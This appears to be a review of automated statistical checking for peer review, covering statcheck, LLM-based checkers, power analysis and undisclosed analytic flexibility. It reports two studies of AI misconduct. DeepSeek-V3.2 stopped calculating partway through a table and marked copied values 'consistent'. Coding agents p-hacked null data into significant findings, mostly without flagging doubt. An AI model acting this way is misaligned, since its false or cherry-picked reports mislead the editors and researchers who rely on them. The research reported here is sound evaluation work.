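The larger study probably overstates the problem slightly. When Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with a manual check of 49 articles, statcheck counted 7.2% of p-values as inconsistent and the manual check counted 4.3%. Part of the difference arose because only statcheck treated "p = .000" as an error (a p-value is never exactly zero). The rest came from 11 p-values that authors had adjusted for multiple tests. The two methods nearly agreed on decision inconsistencies, with statcheck finding 1.0% and the manual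 check 0.9%.

Decision inconsistencies were more common among results that authors reported as significant. Authors may check a disappointing p-value more carefully than a welcome one, or round in the direction they prefer. These errors remained after peer review, which suggests that human referees rarely recalculate p-values.

### How often statcheck is right

In 2016 the board of the German Psychological Society complained that nobody knew how often statcheck was right, according to a reply by the tool's developers (*Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*, 2016). The developers then tested statcheck on 48 articles in which other researchers had already checked 1,120 significant results by hand (*The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*).

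The program found 685 of the 1,120 results, or 61%. For nearly the same articles, Nuijten and colleagues had earlier reported 67.5%, and *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports 57.9%.

LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018) gives statcheck an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9% on the results it found, depending on the settings. Accuracy overstates performance when most p-values are right. At 96.2%, statcheck classified 659 of the 685 results correctly, but only 34 were inconsistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 95%.

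On default settings, statcheck caught all 34 inconsistencies and also flagged 26 of the 651 consistent results. Its false-alarm rate was only 4%, but 26 of its 60 flags were wrong.

Eighteen of those 26 are arguable. Seven were for "p = .000", and another 11 were for results that paired a corrected p-value with uncorrected degrees of freedom. If these count as errors, as they do in the developers' stricter analysis, 52 of the 60 flags were right. The other eight were one-sided tests that statcheck had treated as two-sided. Turning on its search for words like "one-tailed" cut these false alarms from eight to one, but also made statcheck miss five real inconsistencies.

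### What statcheck cannot read

The bigger weakness is that statcheck did not find 39% of the results. In the earlier manual comparison, 201 of the missed results had another number between the test statistic and the p-value, as in "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02". Another 150 were in tables.

Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 short strings of made-up results. Statcheck missed results with a semicolon in place of a comma, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or a comma in a large number, as in t(1,234). It also missed any result with an effect size before the p-value, although reporting guidelines increasingly ask authors to include effect sizes. In other strings, it misread different statistics as chi-squared tests. One was R², a measure of how well a model fits the data, and misreading it could cause a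 false alarm.

Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck, whether for single manuscripts or whole literatures. He developed an alternative, get.stats, which detected all 187 strings, but he chose the strings himself. His test therefore shows which formats cause trouble but not how often authors use them. The manual comparisons are better evidence of that, and they suggest that statcheck finds around 60% of results in psychology journals that follow APA style. It presumably finds far fewer in other fields.

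The developers don't appear to have published a reply. Böschen cites version 1.4.0, and R Observatory's *statcheck* (2024) dates version 1.5.0 to February 2024, so his results may not all apply to the current release. Most bug fixes wouldn't address his objection that statcheck's output omits results the program can't read. Authors may therefore take a report with no errors to mean that their numbers are right, when the program has checked only some of them.

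Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, argues that statcheck also mishandles corrections for multiple tests. Researchers who run three tests may multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. A p-value of 0.01 then becomes 0.03 and no longer matches its test statistic, so statcheck flags it as inconsistent. Statcheck also fails to detect when a necessary correction is missing.

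In the validity study by statcheck's developers, 97 of the 798 inconsistencies (12%) in articles that mentioned one of five common corrections were connected with a correction. Corrections therefore cause some false alarms, but they don't explain most of the flags. Omitting a correction doesn't make the reported numbers contradict each other, so the complaint that statcheck misses these omissions is about a flaw it doesn't check for.

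### Journals that use it

Some publishers use statcheck in their publication process. PsychOpen, an open-access psychology publisher, asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before it publishes their articles. *statcheck on the web* (Nuijten and Epskamp, 2024) offers an online version and a test version of a Word add-in, so authors can also check a manuscript as they write.

*Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline*, by Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts, compares two journals that adopted statcheck, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that did not. It covers more than 7,000 articles from before and after the adoption. Both ordinary and decision inconsistencies fell much more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

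This is decent evidence that the tool helps, but the journals chose to adopt it, and journals that care about reporting errors may also have been addressing them in other ways. The researchers also used statcheck to count the errors, so the count would fall whether an author corrected a flagged result or rewrote it in a format that statcheck can't read. Correcting a typo is the more obvious response, so reformatting probably explains little of the decline.

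### When the model does the arithmetic

Medical papers often omit the test statistics that statcheck needs. Piper, Dobbins and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on Bar-Sela et al*, criticise a study of 102 cancer patients on immunotherapy, 34 of whom also used cannabis. According to the study's text, 19% of the patients on immunotherapy alone and 67% of the cannabis users had liver metastases, with p = 0.89. Recalculating from those percentages gives p < 0.0001. A reader could find this contradiction with an online calculator, but statcheck couldn't, because the sentence contains no test statistic.

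The study's table gives 32.3% for the cannabis users and p = 0.2157. Those two numbers agree with each other if the p-value comes from a chi-squared test with Yates's correction, which Piper and colleagues think was used for most of the table. The 67% in the text is about 100% minus 32.3%, so the text may mistakenly give the share of patients without metastases.

Piper and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1 found errors in this paper that the older GPT-4o missed, but they tested only one paper and already knew its errors. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and limitations of a large language model in the statistical review*, ran a proper test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on medical papers.

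They concentrated on chi-squared tests, which compare the counts in a table (such as how many patients recovered on each of two treatments) with the counts expected if there were no difference. Since the papers print the counts, a reviewer can recalculate both the test statistic, χ², and the p-value. Statcheck takes the reported χ² as given and recalculates only the p-value.

Dong and colleagues developed a long prompt through dozens of rounds of trial and error on 20 papers, then tested it on 20 others. The prompt contains the formulas, the rules for choosing between tests, and instructions to find the data, pick the right test and work through the formula step by step. A senior statistician worked out the correct answers with the statistics package SPSS.

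| What the model checked | Items | Authors' errors | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | 148 | 26 | 25 | 0 |
| χ² value | 97 | 23 | 21 | 3 |
| P-value | 97 | 17 | 15 | 1 |

The model judged 94 of the 97 p-values correctly (96.9%). But 80 of the 97 were correctly reported, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 82.5%. The model caught 15 of the 17 incorrect p-values (88%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 97%) and wrongly flagged 1 of the 80 correct ones.

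These are good results, but the false-alarm rate of 1 in 80 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 6.8%. Suppose the model checked 1,000 p-values from psychology, of which about 97 would be wrong. It would catch about 86 of the errors and, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 80, also flag about 11 correct values, so 88% of its flags would be right. At 6.8%, it would flag about 61 correct values, and that share would fall to 58%.

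The 17 errors are also not all contradictions. Dong and colleagues counted a p-value as wrong if it came from an unsuitable test, even when the arithmetic was correct. Judging from the study's breakdown of errors, this applies to at least five of the 17. Many of the errors may come from a single manuscript, in which only one of 12 pairs of χ² and p-values was correct. A detection rate from so few papers could easily change with another sample.

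A more serious problem arose with a manuscript that Dong and colleagues left out of these figures because the model repeatedly failed on it. The manuscript had 33 results to check, in a table that ran over several pages. The model started by calculating each one as instructed, but partway through it stopped calculating, copied the reported χ² and p-values, and marked them as "consistent". An editor who saw only the final output would think the model had checked every number.

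The published figures are a best case because they leave out the paper where the model failed worst. The breakdown lists at least one wrong p-value in that manuscript. If the model missed just that one, its detection rate would fall to 15 out of 18, or 83%.

When given the same manuscript five times, the model also sometimes skipped part of the work. On two manuscripts, this happened in two of the five runs. The values it did report were very similar from run to run, so an editor could catch some of these omissions by running the check several times, though this would take longer.

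Dong and colleagues also describe an anchoring effect, in which the values printed in a paper influenced the model's own answers. Their clearest examples come from developing the prompt. When the model's calculation disagreed with the paper, it often adopted the paper's value, until they told it to report its own. They also asked it to carry out Fisher's exact test, which suits tables with small counts but takes much more arithmetic. With large datasets the calculation failed, and the model gave the paper's p-value as its answer. They then had the model only identify where Fisher's test was necessary and left the calculation to a person with statistical software.

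The evidence for anchoring in the final test is weaker. The model made many of its mistakes on the manuscript where only one pair in 12 was correct, but that manuscript also had the most errors to miss. Dong and colleagues suggest a better experiment: remove the reported statistics from a paper and see whether the model can still calculate them.

The model did not save time either. It took a median of 407 seconds per paper, compared with 374 for the statistician, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 407 seconds covers only the model's "deep thinking" and excludes the time a person would need to check the output.

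DeepSeek-V3.2 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may well be more reliable. But Ajayi (2026) tested six chatbots on statistical tasks and found that none was fully accurate at analysing this kind of table. DeepSeek was one of the three that performed poorly overall. There is also little reason to have a language model do this arithmetic when ordinary software does it perfectly.

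### When the model reads and code calculates

Pleunes split the job between a language model and a script. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, reads the article in 500-word pieces and lists the test type, test statistic, degrees of freedom, and p-value for each result it finds, along with whether the test was one-sided. A Python script then recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one, much as statcheck does. The whole process runs three times per paper, and the most frequent output is used.

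Pleunes's test is the closest to a direct comparison with statcheck because it used articles from statcheck's own validity study. He left out eight of the 48 articles because his copies were missing tables that contained results. The table uses the stricter definition of an error, which includes reporting "p = .000".

| | statcheck, default | statcheck, one-sided search on | GPT-4o-mini and Python |
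|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 48 | 48 | 40 |
| Results to find | 1,120 | 1,120 | 869 |
| Results found | 685 (61%) | 685 (61%) | 805 (93%) |
| Inconsistencies caught | 52 | 47 | 60 |
| Inconsistencies missed, among results found | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 1 | 4 |

The 93% and 61% are not strictly comparable, because dropping eight articles with missing tables made the task easier. But this can explain only part of the difference. Even if the script had found nothing in those eight articles, it would have found 805 of the 1,120 results, or 72%.

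Pleunes also reports a figure of 98.4% after excluding 51 results that he thinks did not belong in the answer key, mostly because the article reported no p-value. He is probably right about them, but he excluded them after seeing what the script had missed, so 93% is the safer figure.

The two tools were about equally reliable on the results that each could read. Three of the script's four false alarms happened because the model confused "<" with ">", and the fourth because it mistook a one-sided test for a two-sided one. The script also missed one inconsistency because of a bug in its Python code, since fixed, that treated 4.00 as 4.0 and so allowed too much rounding. The model seems to have used context to identify one-sided tests better than statcheck's word search did, although mistakes that didn't affect the verdict would have gone unnoticed.

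A checker that uses a language model could also invent results. The script found five that were not in the answer key, and Pleunes located all five in the articles. (He also found that the published validity study of statcheck contained a wrong number, with five false alarms printed where the correct count was one. Its authors have corrected it.)

The script cost about two cents per paper and took a little over two minutes. A 2025 conference abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS) also reports "marked improvements" over statcheck with GPT-4o-mini, but it adds little evidence because it gives no figures and may describe the same project.

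This is only one student project on 40 psychology papers. The answer key covered only significant results from three kinds of test, and the articles were web pages, which convert to text more cleanly than the PDFs that journals usually receive. The comparison also did not measure performance on tables, which statcheck rarely reads and where a better reader would help most.

### When reading is the hard part

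The same approach worked badly for detecting impossible means. Pleunes used GPT-4o, a larger model, to find means that the GRIM test could check, along with their sample sizes, and again did the arithmetic in Python. He ran it on 40 articles that Brown and Heathers had already examined by hand.

The script flagged 117 means as impossible, but Brown and Heathers had marked only 20 of those, so its precision was 17%. They had marked 61 impossible means in total, so its detection rate was 33%. Brown warned that their notes are not a perfect answer key, but missing notes are unlikely to account for most of the other 97 flags. The script also flagged 13 means in ten articles that contained nothing the GRIM test could check.

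Checking a mean takes simpler arithmetic than checking a p-value, so calculation wasn't the problem. A t-value, its degrees of freedom and its p-value usually appear in one sentence, whereas a mean may be in the results section, its sample size in the methods section, and the description of the scale somewhere else. Most of the false alarms happened because the model mistook averages of continuous measurements for averages of whole numbers, the only kind the test works on.

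The script missed 41 impossible means. More than half were in tables it couldn't extract, and in seven cases the model picked the wrong sample size. The script also gave the model only 1,000 words at a time, which made it harder to connect numbers from different parts of a paper. A newer model that reads the whole article at once might do much better, but Pleunes did not test one.

### Dividing the work

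The evidence favours using a model to find and label the numbers, and ordinary code to recalculate them. Code computes the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, so the reported p-value can't influence the result, and code doesn't stop halfway through a long table. This evidence is indirect, because Dong and colleagues used different models, papers and tests from Pleunes, and no study has compared this arrangement with having the model do the calculations too, with everything else held constant. Still, most of the failures in Dong and colleagues' study are ones that code would prevent, and Pleunes found that even a small model can read simple results reliably.

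Manusights, a commercial service, already works this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracts the numbers, then code recalculates the p-values and runs GRIM and related tests. The model does not decide the verdict. When a paper mentions a correction for multiple testing near a p-value, the system displays a note instead of recalculating that p-value. This avoids the false alarms that Schmidt complained about, but it leaves those results unchecked. This description comes from the vendor and is not evidence of how well the service works.

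The extracted numbers then need to be checked. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system for combining the results of many studies, has a second model compare every extracted number with the paper's text. The system accepts a number only if, allowing for rounding, it appears in the results section, a table or a figure caption. This should catch invented numbers, but it would help less with the GRIM errors, where a sample size could be a real number from the paper but belong to a different group.

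In a review of AI-assisted peer review, Babker calls automated statistical checks a reliable first pass. That description fits statcheck for the results it can read, but an editor also needs to know which results it did not check. A model could help by listing every p-value in the manuscript, including those reported without enough information to recalculate them.

A model paired with code probably beats statcheck at finding ordinary test results in psychology papers. It is still unknown whether a general model reviewer does. In both main studies, the instructions specified exactly which numbers the model should look for. The AAAI-26 reviewer could run Python, but its published results don't show how often it recalculated a p-value.

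## Can models recognise a study that is too small for its claim?

No published study appears to have planted an underpowered design in a manuscript and measured how often model reviewers catch it. Several studies of parts of this task suggest that language models are good at finding a study's sample size and fairly good at putting it into a formula. But the formula also needs an effect size, and manuscripts often don't include a defensible one.

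### Power for comparing two means

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, treat one group, and compare the average scores. The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With n people in each group and a two-sided test at the 0.05 level,

power ≈ Φ(d × √(n/2) − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below x, and 1.96 is the cutoff for significance. If the true effect is d = 0.5 and each group has 20 people, the first term is 0.5 × √10 = 1.58. Subtracting 1.96 gives −0.38, and Φ(−0.38) is about 35%. The exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the standard deviation from a small sample, gives 34%.

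Rearranging the formula gives the sample needed for 80% power, the usual target: n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d². For d = 0.5 this is 63 people per group, or 64 by the exact method. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs a sample four times as large.

| People per group | Power if d = 0.3 | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 0.8 | Smallest significant estimate of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 34% | 69% | 0.64 |
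| 64 | 39% | 80% | 99% | 0.35 |
| 200 | 85% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.20 |

The study with 20 people per group could have 15% power or 69%, depending on the true effect.

### Why a significant result doesn't rescue a small study

Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size, so a significant result does not show that the sample was large enough, as authors sometimes argue it does. With 20 people per group, only estimates above about d = 0.64 are significant. If the true effect is 0.5, a study that estimated it perfectly would report a non-significant result, and any study that got a significant result in the right direction would overstate the effect by at least 28%. The significant estimates would average about 0.87, or 1.7 times the true value, compared with about 0.57 with 64 people per group.

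The exaggeration can also spread to later studies. A team that took the 0.87 at face value would calculate that 22 people per group gives 80% power, when it really gives 37%.

### Finding the right sample size

A reviewer has to find the number of people in the analysis that supports the main claim, which can be much smaller than the number in the abstract. A paper with 200 participants might base its headline claim on a subgroup of 40, with 20 in each condition. Dropouts and under-enrolment can also shrink a sample. One of the clinical trials examined in *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments* (Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2025) had planned for about 50 participants but enrolled 38.

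Models are good at the simple version of this task, which is finding a study's sample size. Shin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the protocols and analysis plans for 15 trials, with a median length of 178 pages, and it found the planned sample size in 14. For the other trial, it said it could not find the number, which is better than inventing one. In *An automated tool to improve scientific manuscripts* (2025), the psychologist Daniël Lakens also calls ChatGPT "surprisingly good" at retrieving information such as sample sizes.

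*Beyond human gold standards* tested several models on 1,020 abstracts. The models had an advantage over people when an abstract gave only the size of each group and the reader had to add them up. An individual human reviewer's accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on those abstracts, while the models' accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower. Twenty-two abstracts gave no sample size. When at least three models agreed that it was missing, they were right more than 90% of the time, and they caught 90% of the real omissions.

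These tests mostly require one headline number per study. Matching a sample size to a particular result is harder. In a failed attempt to automate the GRIM test, GPT-4o picked the wrong sample size for several means. A psychology paper with five experiments, each with its own exclusions, would probably cause the same problem.

### Choosing an effect size

The reviewer then needs an effect size to put into the formula. The reviewer can start with the authors' assumption, but it may be far too optimistic. On his blog, Lakens asks students to question a study whose authors planned to detect a placebo effect of d = 0.69 because an earlier study had found an effect that large for reward learning. In a simple two-group experiment, d = 0.69 requires about 34 people per group. If the real effect were half as large, that sample would give 29% power. The authors' arithmetic could be correct, so a reviewer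 would have to know something about placebo effects to object.

Authors often report too little about their sample size for a reviewer to challenge it. *On the reproducibility of power analyses in motor behavior research* (McKay, 2023) found that these analyses commonly lacked the information needed to reproduce them. Charles notes in a tutorial for beginners that authors who do report a power analysis often fail to justify the smallest effect they want to detect.

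The tutorial also describes sensitivity power analysis, which avoids choosing a single effect size by taking the sample as given and calculating the smallest effect it could reliably detect. With 20 people per group, a study has 80% power only if d is at least 0.91. A model reviewer could report that figure without knowing the field, and the manuscript's authors would have to explain why they expected such a large effect. An editor would still need to judge their explanation.

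A power calculation is also only one way to justify a sample size. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists six, including collecting data from almost the whole population, aiming for a certain precision, and admitting that time or money set the limit. A reviewer that demanded a power calculation from every paper would wrongly flag some good studies. But "we could only afford 20 people per group" explains the sample size without making it large enough to support a strong claim.

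### The observed-power fallacy

The effect size a study found is always available, and putting it into the power formula gives "observed" or "post-hoc" power. For a given test, this is the p-value on a different scale, so it adds no new information. In the formula above, replacing the true d with the observed d turns the first term into the study's test statistic. Whatever the sample size, a result with p = 0.05 has a test statistic of 1.96, so its observed power is Φ(0), or 50%. Observed power is 73% if p = 0.01 and 25% if p = 0.20.

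A non-significant result always has observed power below about 50%, so authors can always blame the sample size. *DiaGuide-LLM*, a study of language models for diabetes education, compared evaluation times between groups of 890 and 920 observations. The difference was tiny (d = −0.066), and the researchers reported an "achieved power of only 29.2%" and urged caution. But that figure is just the p-value of about 0.16 in another form. If the observations were independent, the comparison had 80% power to detect an effect as small as d = 0.13, so the sample was large enough for most purposes.

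Replication Index, a blog on replication in psychology, objects that critics of observed power are inconsistent. They encourage authors to report the observed effect size but dismiss the power calculated from it, although both contain the same noise and bias. The objection is fair as a point about effect sizes, which readers should also treat cautiously, especially in small studies. But it doesn't help a referee with a single manuscript, because the calculated power adds no information beyond the p-value.

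A stricter view is that only a planned test has power, not a completed study. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the blog, attributes this view to Pek and colleagues and argues against it. A referee can avoid the dispute by asking what power the design would have for an effect size chosen independently of the results.

A model reviewer should therefore be able to reject observed power as a justification for a sample size. It should also avoid relying on observed power in its own assessment, a real risk because the observed effect size is usually the easiest one to find in the manuscript.

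### Doing the calculation

Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 24 sample-size problems from a textbook and a teaching website. GPT-4's answers were off by an average of 4% to 5%, and GPT-4o's by about 3%. Errors of this size barely matter to a referee. If the right answer is 64 people per group and the model calculates 61, a study with 61 per group would have 78% power instead of 80%.

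Both models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In two of the comparisons between groups, the usual answer was one person per group too low (23 instead of 24, and 41 instead of 42). The approximate formula above also gives 63 instead of 64, so the models may have used it or a similar one. A few errors were larger. For one problem with a correct answer of 19, GPT-4 gave 17 in the first round and 24 in the second. A model that can run code should avoid most of these errors.

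Every problem came with all the numbers needed to solve it. Sebo and Wang avoided published articles because these often omit some of those numbers, but a model reviewer will have to assess manuscripts with the same gaps. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a randomised trial comparing PowerGPT, an interactive tool for planning studies, with traditional methods. Researchers can tell a planning tool what effect they expect, but a model reviewer has only the manuscript.

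Published power calculations can contain mistakes that a reviewer could catch by redoing them. In *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations*, Thibault, Zavalis and colleagues studied calculations made with G*Power, a popular free program. For one design that measures each group repeatedly, the program gives a required sample size of either 34 or 128 people, depending on which option the user selects. A model that can run code would be well suited to checking such calculations, provided the manuscript's authors say which options they used.

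### Checking that a justification is there

Most of the direct work on sample-size reporting tests whether authors explain their sample, not whether the sample is large enough. The standard checklist in medicine, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), has dozens of items, including one on how the researchers determined sample size.

Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, had models read whole articles and mark each CONSORT item "met" or "not met". On 50 trials that people had already labelled, GPT-4o-mini was right 97% of the time when it marked an item "met". Its "not met" verdicts, which matter more to a reviewer looking for flaws, were less reliable. The model wrongly marked 23% of the reported items "not met". The published accuracy figures imply that about three-quarters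 of all the items were reported, so a little under 60% of the model's "not met" verdicts were right.

Counting only the model's high-confidence verdicts raised accuracy from 81% to 92%. Both figures are for all items combined, and the sample-size item could be easier than average because authors often put the calculation in its own paragraph.

Other models may make the opposite mistake. According to a review posted on PREreview, models tested on 52 life-science papers in a preprint tended to report that authors had followed a practice when they hadn't. A model with that bias would miss a deleted sample-size justification.

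Scores also vary widely between models. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave the same 20 trials to three models. ChatGPT-4o scored average compliance at 81%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 55%. Agreement on individual items was between 0.31 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody scored the trials by hand, so the study doesn't show which model was most accurate.

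The paper itself shows how a sample-size justification can be present but inadequate. In the section on sample size, the researchers say they fixed 20 trials in advance as adequate, name no expected effect, and report observed power above 0.999. The observed power adds nothing to the p-value below 0.001 that they also report. Twenty trials were evidently enough to show such large differences between the models, but the same wording might pass a checklist in a study where the sample was far too small.

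Outside medicine, the most relevant tool is Metacheck, formerly Papercheck, which Lakens develops with Lisa DeBruine. According to Scienceverse's *Modules*, part of the software's documentation, its power module finds sentences about power analysis by matching text patterns. If the user opts in, a language model then extracts the test, sample size, significance level, power and effect size. The stated goal is to check that authors report these details fully enough to reproduce the analysis. The developers say such tools should have published error rates, but the module's description doesn't give one.

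In a demonstration in Scienceverse's *metacheck*, a language model received 13 sentences from psychology papers that contained the word "power" and a number. It rejected one about PowerPoint and classified eight as power analyses planned in advance, but it found an effect size in only one of the eight. This is partly because it read each sentence alone, and phrases such as "this difference" refer to a number given elsewhere.

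According to one of the eight, 7 people per group would give 95% power "to detect an effect". The model reported a significance level of 0.05, although the sentence doesn't give one. The conventional value is a reasonable guess, but filling it in defeats the purpose of checking for missing information. The tool also doesn't calculate the effect size those numbers imply. For an ordinary two-group comparison, it is about d = 2.1, roughly the difference in height between men and women. A competent referee would want to know why the authors expected an effect that large.

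### How to plant the flaw

The most direct way to plant low power is to shrink the sample, but other results then have to change too. For example, a paper with 64 people per group might report d = 0.5, t(126) = 2.83, p = 0.005. If the tester changes only the 64 to 20, the test statistic no longer matches the sample size, and a reviewer could catch that without thinking about power. Recalculating the test with the same d gives t(38) = 1.58, p = 0.12, so the paper no longer has a significant result to base a claim on. The tester also has to raise the effect to, say, d = 0.75, which gives p = 0.02, and then change the averages, confidence intervals, participant demographics, tables and abstract to match. The resulting paper resembles real underpowered studies, which also need a large estimated effect to reach significance.

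Deleting the sample-size justification is much easier, but it tests whether a reviewer notices a missing explanation. A study with 64 people per group has the same power after the deletion, so the reviewer should ask for the explanation rather than call the study underpowered. Evaluations should report results for deletions separately from results for studies that are too small. Litvak's results suggest that models would do worse on the deletions.

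The tester could also keep a small sample of 20 people per group and add a power calculation that assumes d = 0.91. The calculation would be correct, but the assumed effect would be unreasonably large. To let a reader see this, the paper's introduction could cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) with an average effect of 0.3. A reviewer would then have to connect two distant passages, as a good referee would.

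### What should count as catching it

The scorer should credit a comment only if it identifies the right test and its sample size, gives either the power for a stated effect or the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and says which claim this undermines. A stock remark that the sample is small shouldn't count, since a model could write it about every paper. A comment like this one would earn credit: "With 20 people per group, the main comparison has 34% power for d = 0.5, so the estimate of 0.75 is probably too high, and the abstract shouldn't present it as the size of the benefit." The scorer can check the 34% with ordinary software instead of relying on a language model to decide whether the comment is close enough.

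The test should also include matched versions of each paper with, for example, 20, 64 and 200 people per group. If d = 0.5 is a reasonable expectation, a reviewer that accounts for power should object to the version with 20 per group but not the one with 200. Some of the sound papers should also have small samples. If earlier work firmly establishes an effect of d = 1.5, 20 people per group give over 99% power, so a reviewer that looks only at sample size would wrongly flag the study.

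Models find a lot to criticise even in good work. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview wrote an average of 16 comments on the highly rated papers and 22 on the poorly rated ones. A model that writes 16 comments on a strong paper could easily include a stock remark about sample size. Counting how often that remark appears in each group would show whether it is informative.

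## Can a reviewer detect analytic choices that the authors did not disclose?

A reviewer who has only the manuscript usually can't detect undisclosed analytic choices, because a result picked from many attempts can look the same as one planned in advance. No published study appears to have tested whether model reviewers can tell which human-written papers were p-hacked. In the closest test, which used papers written by AI systems, a language model did about as well as chance until it could also see logs and code.

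### How small choices add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulations to measure how much flexibility in analysis inflates the false-positive rate. They generated random data for groups of 20 people with no real difference between the groups, so every significant result was a false positive. A single planned test would give a false positive 5% of the time. They instead ran several analyses on the same data and counted a false positive if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05.

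| Choice | What the researcher can do | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Test two related outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size | Test 20 people per group, then add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Gender | Ignore it, adjust for it, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three conditions, then compare any two or test for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
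| Outcome and sample size | Both of the above | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | All three | 30.9% |
| All four | Everything above | 60.7% |

No single choice raises the false-positive rate above 13%, but all four together raise it to 60.7%, about the chance of at least one false positive in 18 independent tests (1 − 0.95¹⁸). This figure assumes a researcher who uses all four kinds of flexibility whenever necessary to get a significant result, so it isn't an estimate of how many published findings are false. It isn't an upper limit either, because researchers have other choices, such as which participants to exclude.

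Some of these choices look harmless to the people making them. About 70% of behavioural scientists in one survey admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results. In the simulations, a researcher who started with 10 people per group and tested again after each additional person per group, up to 50, got a false positive 22% of the time.

The choices are also easy to defend. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that researchers who excluded reaction times for being "too fast" used cutoffs including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. None of these is necessarily wrong, so a reviewer who sees only "we excluded responses under 200 milliseconds" has little reason to object.

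### Why the reported analysis can look sound

A p-value is valid for an analysis chosen without looking at the results. If the results influence the choice, the same calculation no longer has a 5% false-positive rate, even though every step is correct.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher has two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 minus its p-value, so she is more likely to report it when the p-value is small. If there is no effect, she reports the first analysis half the time. In 4.875% of all datasets, its p-value is below 0.05 and she reports it. When she reports that analysis, the false-positive rate is therefore 9.75% (4.875% ÷ 50%), nearly double the nominal 5%. The only incorrect claim in her paper would be the implied one that she would have reported this analysis whatever it showed.

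Simmons and colleagues also produced a false result with real people. They asked 20 students to listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song. After adjusting for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the control group, according to the students' birth dates, F(1, 17) = 4.92, p = .040. The p-value is correct for that test statistic, so a program such as statcheck would find nothing wrong.

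A reviewer would reject the conclusion because a song can't change someone's birth date. If the claim had been plausible, the reviewer would have had only weaker clues, such as the small sample and the adjustment for father's age. The reviewer could ask what the result was without that adjustment.

### When the disclosure is missing

Litvak deleted the preregistration and full-disclosure statements from a psychology paper, and none of the systems he tested generated a question about them. This included the system that wrote the most comments, so a tendency to write short reviews can't explain the omission. Litvak argues that a careful reviewer would have asked whether the study had any unreported measures.

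That is one omission in one paper, but the other six errors that every system missed were omissions too. Litvak doesn't report how many of the 93 errors that at least one system caught were omissions, so his results don't give a detection rate for them.

He links this failure to *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can identify what someone has removed from a document. The model gets both the original and the edited version, so in principle it only has to compare them, but according to Litvak, models still do badly. A peer reviewer has a harder job because it sees only the edited version and must know what a complete paper would have contained. *AbsenceBench* dates from mid-2025, and newer models may be better at the comparison, but Litvak's tests in 2026 suggest that the problem persisted.

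To notice a missing disclosure, a reviewer has to check the manuscript against a list of expected statements. Models can do this when given a list, as they do with the CONSORT checklist for clinical trials, but Litvak's systems apparently didn't apply one to these disclosures on their own.

### Significant findings from data with no effects

Coding agents, which are language models that can read files and run programs, can search through analyses much faster than a person. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, at two follow-ups. The agents had to use a standard regression method but could choose the outcome, the follow-up, the control variables and any subgroup of participants.

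The prompt said a team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It encouraged the agent to explore the data, but also to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives. A single planned test would be significant in about 5 of the 100 trials.

| Agent | Reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports whose opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
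|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 35% |

Each of the agents' analyses was sound on its own. In a related simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues took analyses that agents had chosen and ran them on new datasets that contained no real effect. These gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the correct 5%. The false positives in the table therefore come from how the agents selected their analyses.

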